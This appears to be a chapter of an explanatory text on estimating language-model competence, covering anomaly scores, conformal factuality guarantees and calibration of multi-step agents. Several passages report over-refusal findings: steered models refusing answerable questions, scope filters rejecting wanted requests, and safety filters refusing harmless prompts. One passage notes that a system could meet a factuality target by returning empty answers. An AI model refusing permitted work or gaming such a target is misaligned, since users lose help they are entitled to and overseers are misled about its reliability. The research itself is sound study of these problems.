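A user might ask for the capital of France in Faroese, a language with fewer than 100,000 speakers. The words are rare on the web, so an anomaly score based on tokens would be high. But the fact is extremely common, and a model that can read the question will probably answer it correctly. Rejecting the prompt would therefore be a mistake, as it would be for the stonefly that lost two legs in the net.

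In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If a user changes the puzzle so that the boat holds all three, the prompt still looks familiar, because nearly every word matches text that appears many times in the model's training data. Yet the model may repeat the usual seven-crossing solution when one crossing is enough.

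A question about who holds a certain office still looks familiar after an election changes the answer. If the election came after the end of the training data, the model's answer will be out of date, and no measurement of the input alone can reveal the problem. The same is true when taxonomists move a species to another genus.

The last user asks when the botanist Elspeth Tarrow was born, but no such botanist exists. The question is fluent and of a common type. The name is rare, but so are the names of millions of real people, including some the model can answer questions about accurately.

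A competence model that relied only on the prompt's overall unfamiliarity would probably reject the Faroese question, which the language model can answer, and accept the other three.

Unfamiliarity is still some evidence of error. Suresh and colleagues added typos to questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing capitals. With a typo in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model.

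Even with typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini was right 69% of the time. A system that rejected all of these prompts would lose more than two right answers for every wrong one it avoided. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised, the same rate of typos lowered Llama's accuracy only from 53.7% to 46.3%. Part of its larger drop on the original exam may therefore come from typos disrupting its recall of memorised questions.

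### Improbable tasks and answers

Early evidence that familiarity matters came from tasks with a fixed rule. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word would stay sensitive to probability even where probability should be irrelevant. They predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer is an improbable string. They expected a smaller drop when the input is improbable.

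A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and decoding it takes the same steps for any message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was improbable.

This is a problem for anomaly detection because the encoded prompt is gibberish in both cases, so a score for the prompt cannot distinguish them. The probability of the right answer matters more, but the system does not have it. The probability of the answer it gives is a poor substitute, since a typical-sounding wrong answer can score highly.

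Training for reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on shift ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing word order. o1 did substantially better than earlier models in many of the tests, but on all four tasks it was still more accurate when the right answer was probable. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

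### Distances between texts

The reference distribution is much clearer for a model trained on one task. In 2022 Jie Ren and colleagues studied summarisation and translation models, whose training examples are available. A model trained to summarise BBC articles often failed on CNN articles by producing the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

Their detector averages the features of all the tokens in a text and measures the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the average for the training texts. According to *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), the averaging can hide anomalies. In a simplified version of the paper's example, every training text has two tokens, with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a foreign text has two tokens, with features (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

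AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, each token z_t gets a weight that grows with w · z_t, and the text gets the value

v = Σ_t a_t (w · z_t), where a_t = exp(β w · z_t) / Σ_s exp(β w · z_s)

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of the training text have products of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so v is 1.93. Both tokens of the foreign text have a product of 0, so v is 0. The method computes the same kind of value for the training texts as a whole, squares its difference from v and sums the squares over several directions. If β is 0, all tokens have equal weight, and with enough directions the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

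Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a summariser trained on BBC articles. The table gives the AUROC for separating new BBC articles from other texts. The last row uses the summary's perplexity instead of the article's features.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
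| Perplexity of summary | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 |

The Mahalanobis distance worked well on obviously different kinds of text but poorly on news from another publisher, where AP-OOD helped most. Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means the model was usually more confident in its summaries of these than of BBC articles. A stock sentence about copyright could easily cause this.

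With the threshold set to accept 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of texts from other sources, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. For English-to-French translation, AP-OOD accepted 70.4% of such texts and the best earlier method accepted 77.1%. These tests measure only whether a detector recognises the source of a text, not whether the summary or translation is good.

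### Scores for the next token

Liu and colleagues adapted two anomaly scores for image classifiers to language models, treating each token as a choice among classes. Both scores use z, the features that the network computes just before the logits, and normally require μ, the average of z over the training data.

The first score, NCI, measures how closely the features point towards the weights w of the top token:

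NCI = w · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

The second, fDBD, measures how far the features are from the point where another token would have the highest logit. If the top two logits are 12 and 10 and the weight vectors of the two tokens are 4 units apart, this distance is (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5. fDBD averages the distances for the most probable alternatives and divides by ‖z − μ‖. Both methods score a whole answer by averaging over its tokens.

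Since μ is not available, Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point at which the logits are most nearly equal, which they could calculate from the network's weights. For the Llama model they studied most closely, this point is zero, so NCI is the largest logit divided by the length of the feature vector. On a set of common-sense questions, this version had an AUROC of 0.661 for separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.628 for a version with μ estimated from the set's training questions.

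With this substitution, the scores no longer compare the prompt with a reference distribution. They measure how clearly the network prefers one token to the others, so they are more like a confidence score than a test for unfamiliar inputs. This is not a disadvantage in a competence model.

The table compares the scores with perplexity and semantic entropy on the common-sense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

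| AUROC | Llama 3B, CSQA | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3B, AQuA | Qwen 7B, CSQA | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | Qwen 7B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The new scores did better throughout and slowed the model by only about 2%. However, semantic entropy was computed from three samples per question here, compared with ten in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. Another method that compares samples reached 0.762 for Qwen on GSM8K, close to the 0.772 of fDBD. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

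### A model with known training data

Nobody outside a company can be sure which texts fall outside its model's training distribution, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on data they controlled. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These should contain no typos, so stories with typos were outside the training distribution. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text divided into tokens.

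Unfamiliarity was measured with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations in one layer of a model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features correspond to concepts people can recognise. When every word in a story had a typo, the autoencoder used nearly 30% more features than it did for the clean text.

Their energy score combines the quality of the description with the rarity of its features. If h is the activation vector, ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and f_i the strength of feature i, the score is

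‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ_i f_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the typical reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and p_i is the share of that data on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 1 adds 6.9 to the score if it is active on 0.1% of the training data, 2.2 if it is active on 10%, and 0 if it is active on 50%.

The score separated clean stories from misspelled ones better than two older measures did:

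| AUROC | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

It also responded to style. The average was 528 for the original stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half the words and 600 for Shakespeare.

The results are harder to interpret for Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 80% of the words raised the average energy of the stories from 772 to 859, but the scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama's training data already contained many typos. Another group had trained the autoencoder for Llama on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Its values of s and p_i describe those conversations, so the score measures how unusual a prompt is compared with them, not with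 Llama's own training data, which is unknown.

A competence model needs a score that predicts errors on individual prompts. In the exam experiment, accuracy fell and the number of active features rose as typos became more common, but these are averages for each typo rate, so they do not show that the model failed on the prompts with the most active features. The jailbreak experiment came closer to testing this. A detector that used only the number of additional features distinguished successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

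### Features for known names

The question about the invented botanist requires a narrower signal of whether the model has any information about this name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find such signals in Gemma 2. Some features respond to names the model has information about, across athletes, films, cities and songs, and others respond to names it has no information about.

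These features affect what the model does. Strengthening the features for unknown names made the chat version of the model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, while strengthening those for known names made it invent facts about unfamiliar things. The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained version, so post-training seems to have used a distinction that the model had already learned.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default when a user asks a question. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress the default ones. The model declines to answer questions about an invented name, such as Michael Batkin, because the name does not activate those suppressing features.

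This resembles the familiarity hypothesis about image classifiers, although neither paper makes the comparison. In both cases the system treats an input as new because familiar features are missing. But a developer has to choose a threshold for the image classifier's largest logit, whereas Claude's refusal is part of the network's own behaviour. Gemma also has features that become active in response to unknown names, so the absence of familiar features is only part of the explanation for that model.

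The two mechanisms can fail in the same way, as the example of the winged elephant suggests. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. According to them, the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model did not know the answer. The mechanism can help with Elspeth Tarrow, but offers little protection against an obscure question about a famous person and none against the altered puzzle.

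### Assistants with one job

Many companies use a language model for a single purpose, such as answering questions about a bank's accounts. The developer can collect examples of the requests the model should handle, and these provide the reference distribution that a general assistant lacks.

The simplest approach is to instruct the model to refuse requests outside its intended tasks. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo et al., 2024) found that this was not enough, and compared it with several kinds of training. In one test, Mistral 7B had to accept language tasks, such as summarising articles and judging film reviews, and reject mathematics and programming. The table shows how often each method rejected requests, including unwanted requests of kinds that did not appear in training.

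| Method | Wanted requests | Unwanted, known kinds | Unwanted, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit-breaker training changes a model's activations on unwanted requests as much as possible, so that the model can no longer respond to them normally. The probe here determines whether the request is accepted.

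Fine-tuning did well on the kinds of request in its training data and badly on new ones, as did the extra "anything else" class in image classifiers. Training on more kinds of unwanted request helped, and Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when varied examples are available. The probe caught most new kinds but rejected almost a fifth of the wanted requests. When the roles were reversed and the model had to accept mathematics and programming, the probe did better, rejecting 93% of the new kinds and only 4% of the wanted requests.

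A developer can also build a gate from wanted requests alone. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) record the ten strongest sparse-autoencoder features in each layer of a Gemma 2 model. They count how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next across the wanted requests. A new request gets a high anomaly score if its features form pairs that were rare or absent in the wanted requests.

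They compare this with the likelihood ratio, which needs a copy of the model fine-tuned on the wanted requests. The ratio is the probability of a request under the fine-tuned copy divided by its probability under the original model. Long or unusual wording lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels. The original model also gives a rough estimate of how common the request is in text generally, which a model of the wanted requests alone cannot do. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, dividing the known probability by the foreign one would have given the best possible ranking.

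The table gives some AUROCs for the smaller model, which has two billion parameters.

| Wanted | Unwanted | Feature pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| One news topic | Three other topics | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Five kinds of voice command | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 kinds of request | Other requests | 0.739 | 0.866 |

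The likelihood ratio was nearly perfect at detecting unwanted texts from a different source, but feature pairs were better at separating news topics. Some mistakes on the news articles were reasonable. When business was the wanted topic, the technology articles that the gate accepted most confidently were mainly about technology companies' earnings.

Neither method worked well on the last task, where the wanted requests range from banking to car repairs. With feature pairs, the gate would have to reject 83% of the wanted requests to catch 95% of the unwanted ones. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features are too coarse to separate so many specific requests. This result is discouraging for a general assistant, where the range of wanted requests is much wider.

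A domain gate also doesn't check whether an answer is right. If a customer asks the bank's assistant about an account that the bank introduced last week, the question is wanted, but the model cannot answer it. The gate mainly keeps incoming questions similar to the held-out ones. The developer can then grade a sample of answers to wanted questions and use the certified thresholds described earlier, as long as the questions and the facts behind them don't change much.

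### General assistants

For a general assistant, the developer has to choose the reference distribution. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations, and no examples of harmful prompts. Its system, T3, converts each new prompt into numerical vectors with three separate language models, compares it with its nearest neighbours, and flags it if its relation to them is unusual.

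On two collections of offensive language, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing methods. But the harmless prompts came from the same collections as the reference prompts, while the offensive texts were social media posts, so T3 may have detected the type of text as well as the harm. Ganguly and colleagues also report that T3 made 75% fewer unnecessary refusals than traditional methods on harmless prompts that look harmful. A difference in the type of text would not easily explain that result.

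T3 is a safety filter that defines normal prompts as acceptable ones. The questions about the ferry, the election and the invented botanist are all acceptable, so the filter should let them through. A developer who wants to catch wrong answers could instead use last month's prompts as the reference distribution and grade a sample of the assistant's answers to them. This would work while people keep asking similar questions, but a major news event could make the sample out of date within a day.

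## Long answers and tasks with many steps

A single decision to answer or reject suits a label, which is either right or wrong, but a page of text can be mostly right. Suppose a language model writes a description of a stonefly genus that makes 20 factual claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being right. If the claims are independent, the whole page is right with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. On average, though, 19 of the 20 claims are right, so a system that accepted only pages likely to be free of errors would throw away much correct text.

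Claims on the same page are rarely independent. If every page is either all right or all wrong, 95% of the pages are free of errors. If no page has more than one error, every page has exactly one, because 20 claims with a 5% error rate average one error per page, and no page is entirely right. A more realistic case lies in between, where the model gets 99% of claims right for nine genera in ten but only 59% for the tenth. The average is still 95%, and 74% of the pages are free of errors. The accuracy of single claims is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of a page.

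### Deleting the weak claims

One remedy is to judge each claim separately and delete the doubtful ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this with a guarantee for the text that remains. Their method, conformal factuality, applies split conformal prediction to whole answers:

1. For each held-out prompt, generate an answer, split it into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
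2. Grade every claim, and find the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false ones. This is just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
3. Sort these thresholds, one per prompt, and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new prompt, delete every claim that scores below the cut-off and merge the rest into a text.

The new answer also has a threshold that would remove all its false claims, although nobody knows it. If the prompts are exchangeable, the rank argument for split conformal prediction shows that this threshold is no higher than the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α. The cut-off then removes every false claim, so

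P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

The claims within an answer can depend on each other in any way, because the proof ranks whole answers.

Removing details from an answer makes it more likely to be correct, just as adding labels to a prediction set makes the set more likely to contain the true label. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. An answer that names only Kentucky would be correct for any birthplace in the state, so it is more likely to be correct than one that also names the town or farm.

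Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three data sets. Their best scoring method counted how many of five further answers supported a claim. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80% when the system deleted about half the claims. On questions from a search engine, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

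When claims are scored by agreement, a false claim that the model repeats in all five further answers gets the top score, and only a cut-off that deletes every claim can remove it. If more than 10% of the held-out answers contained such a claim, and nothing broke the ties between top scores, a 90% target would leave every answer empty.

### Offering several answers

A system can also keep its answers whole and offer more than one. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers one at a time. They discard an answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set, and they stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. In one example, a system's first two draft reports on a chest X-ray mention findings that are not there, so the set has to include the third draft, which is acceptable.

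The method has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. For each combination of thresholds, Quach and colleagues count the held-out prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer, and test whether the true failure rate could exceed the target ε. They correct for testing many combinations, as in the certified thresholds described earlier. Of the combinations that pass, they choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the held-out data, the set for a new prompt then contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε.

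The number of samples needed depends on why the model fails. If each sample has a 0.4 probability of being acceptable, independently of the others, five samples will include an acceptable one 92% of the time. If the model always succeeds on 40% of prompts and never on the rest, more samples will not raise the success rate above 40%. When no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method does not guarantee the target.

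This approach leaves the answers it offers intact, but the reader has to find the acceptable one. A radiologist who can look at the X-ray may find that easy, but it may be impossible for someone who asked because they did not know the answer. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second procedure that selects sentences from the set, with a separate guarantee that all the selected sentences are right.

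### Weaker guarantees for harder questions

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that conformal factuality often deletes too much and that its guarantee holds only on average across prompts. On biographies, the error rate after filtering depended on how often the subject's Wikipedia page had been viewed. They replaced the single cut-off with one that varies with features of the prompt, so that the guarantee holds within each of several groups chosen in advance. Their method keeps more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

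To delete fewer claims, they first learned a weighted combination of four confidence scores that keeps as many claims as possible. They then let the target probability of correctness vary with the kind of prompt. They used one part of the data to estimate, for each kind, the highest probability at which about 70% of the claims are kept, and the rest to set the cut-offs so that these probabilities are right on average within each group.

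The table compares how much text was kept. The first three rows are for GPT-4 and the others are for GPT-3.5, so differences between tasks are partly due to the models.

| Method | Task | Probability of no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Biographies | 80% | About half |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Search questions | About 90% | About three quarters |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Mathematics | About 90% | About nine tenths |
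| Mohri and Hashimoto's score | Medical questions | 90% | 24% |
| Learned score | Medical questions | 90% | 39% |
| Learned score, varying target | Medical questions | 50–85% | At least 70% in most answers |

For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, the 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while the varying target kept almost all of it, with a stated probability of 63%. This makes the filter something like a confidence score for the complete answer again. Readers can see the probability and decide whether to accept the answer, though anyone who needs 90% would still have to reject it.

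### Choosing among whole answers

Deletion does particular harm when claims build on each other. A mathematical solution with one step missing may keep nine tenths of its claims and still not reach a result. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, therefore select complete answers instead of editing them. They score each claim on the assumption that all earlier claims are right, and multiply the scores:

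S = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K

This follows the chain rule of probability, so it allows for dependence between events. If the scores were perfectly calibrated in this sense, S would be the probability that the whole answer is right, and a threshold of 0.9 would limit the error rate to 10%. Real scores are not perfectly calibrated, so the threshold is set using held-out prompts.

The system also needs a way to decline, so Emmenegger and colleagues add "I don't know" to the possible answers with a fixed weight, 0.1 in their experiments. Suppose four of 20 sampled answers pass the threshold. Their total weight is 0.9 × 4/20 = 0.18, so the system picks one of them with probability 0.18/0.28, or 64%, and declines otherwise. If none passes, it always declines. The system therefore declines most often on the prompts that are hardest for the model, whereas deletion removes some of the answers to every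 prompt.

The comparison used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, deletion left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The new method left fewer incomplete, and the solutions it did give became more complete as the target rose. The results on biographies were less clear. A language model acting as judge rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal, so deletion scored higher when the average included refusals. The new method's answers were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim, because the system had declined to answer so many of the other prompts.

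### Testing the guarantee

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims, whereas an empty set always counted as an error in the prediction sets described earlier. If a system exactly meets a 90% target and 30% of its answers are empty, only 60 of every 70 non-empty answers, or 86%, are free of false claims. A system could even meet the target by returning nothing for 90% of prompts and a false claim for the rest.

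*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers and the share that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. In its tests, answers were often of little use at high factuality targets, even though the systems had a reference text, such as the subject's Wikipedia page. A small model that scored claims by checking whether the reference text entails them did at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

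Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when new prompts and answers don't resemble the held-out ones. When they set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by a small Qwen model, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. They also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share fell sharply as they replaced more. Including enough false claims in the held-out data as well brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. To use this fix, a developer would also have to know in advance how common such claims will be.

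Splitting and merging can introduce errors too. Under Mohri and Hashimoto's proof, the developer can grade claims one at a time only if the merged text is correct exactly when all its claims are. A claim such as "it was the first of its kind in Oregon" can become false if the system deletes the sentence that explains what "it" was. Using a language model to make the remaining text read smoothly brings back the risk of made-up claims, which the filter was meant to remove.

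The guarantee also depends on accurate grading, which is unreliable for free text, as described earlier. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers that they graded their 150 answers themselves. Cherian and colleagues needed thousands of graded answers to give guarantees for separate groups, so they used language models as graders. More detailed guarantees require more labels, which makes it harder to grade each answer carefully.

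### Finding the risky part

Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one takes several extra calls to a language model. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for local peaks in uncertainty, using the token probabilities from the original generation. An average hides a single doubtful digit or name among many confident words, as the perplexity example showed. The TRACE score combines a weighted average of token entropy, the highest entropy in any short stretch of text, and the length-adjusted improbability of the chosen tokens. Among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with sharp local peaks were wrong more often.

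A version called TRACE+, fitted to held-out labels, had an average AUROC of 0.792 over four sets of questions, compared with 0.758 for the best earlier likelihood score. The Brier score improved from 0.149 to 0.137. On arithmetic problems, however, scores that compared several candidate answers were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A peak does not prove that the token is wrong, so the method improves the confidence estimate for the whole answer but gives no guarantee about any part of it.

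For step-by-step reasoning, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, do guarantee a part. Their method, CROP, gives each step an error score and keeps the steps before the first one that exceeds a threshold. It chooses the highest threshold λ for which

(1 + number of held-out solutions with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 held-out solutions and α = 0.05, at most four may have an error in the part that is kept. Steps within a solution can depend on each other in any way, as long as whole solutions are exchangeable.

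In one example, James has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model correctly calculates the initial total and the number of water cards left, but then gives the new total as 104, without subtracting the lost cards. The step with this mistake scored 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156. The last four steps, which correctly calculate a percentage from the wrong total, all scored below 0.05. A filter that judged steps separately would have deleted the wrong total and kept the conclusions drawn from it. CROP kept only the first two steps, and a model that continued from there reached the right answer.

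At a 5% risk on school mathematics, CROP kept 82% of the steps and a method that accepts or rejects whole solutions kept 78%, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty. Cheung and colleagues also found that a score with a higher AUROC for single steps sometimes kept less text, because one false alarm near the start discards everything after it.

### When steps change what comes next

An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as searching a database or running code, and uses the results to choose the next action. Suppose an agent audits a patient's record and opens the wrong scan at its third step. Every later step then uses the wrong dates, even if the agent does each one correctly. The agent's earlier actions produce the inputs to its later steps, so the steps are not independent and their inputs do not come from a fixed distribution.

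Calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence for the whole task. Suppose a task succeeds only if both of its steps do, and each step succeeds 90% of the time and gets a confidence of 0.9. Both confidences are calibrated, but the task succeeds 90% of the time if the failures always coincide, 81% if they are independent and 80% if they never coincide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They found that step errors were related in runs of up to 50 steps by four models.

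They also measured calibration at fixed checkpoints along a run. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. For example, suppose agents state a confidence of 0.7 at an early checkpoint, where 80% of runs will succeed, and again at a late one, where 60% of the remaining runs will. If both groups are the same size, the pooled success rate is 70%, and the agents look perfectly calibrated. The late error matters more if that is when the agent sends a payment or deletes a file.

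### Whole runs as examples

The usual guarantees hold again if each complete run counts as one example. *ENCP* (2026) does this for agents that follow written directions through a building. At each step, the agent has a set of plausible actions, and a score measures how badly the correct action fits. The method takes the worst score from each held-out run and applies split conformal prediction to these scores. If the target is 90%, for example, the sets contain the correct action at every step of a new run from the same population of tasks with probability at least 90%, however long the run is and however its steps are related. The agent asks for help when a set is too large.

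The alternative is to divide the permitted error among the steps, so that a 10% risk over 20 steps allows each step 0.5%. This also works however the errors at different steps depend on each other, but *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that it is too cautious when errors tend to occur together, as they do when steps share inputs and a language model. Dividing the error also requires at least 199 held-out examples of every step before conformal prediction can exclude anything, compared with nine whole runs for the worst-score method.

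If each run counts as one example, a hundred runs of 50 steps provide only a hundred examples, even though they contain 5,000 steps. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so it doesn't indicate at step 30 whether a particular run has gone wrong. It also no longer holds if users bring new kinds of task, or if a website or tool that the agent depends on changes.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to deciding when a clinician should review an agent's answer. In 750 cases, 16 agent systems answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. A rule either accepted each answer or sent it to a clinician. The researchers chose the rule that required the least review while meeting a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on held-out cases. Two systems had almost the same accuracy without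 human help, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%, probably because the second system's confidence scores were a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Saved runs were enough for this test because the review came after the agent had finished. If a person can step in halfway, the rest of the run changes, and the developer has to run or simulate the task again under the new rule. Lin and colleagues argue that the system should then estimate whether intervening now would change the outcome, rather than how likely the run is to fail. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent ask when it is unsure what the user meant, and look up a fact it lacks. If the task is impossible, the probability of failure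 is just as high, but neither step will help.
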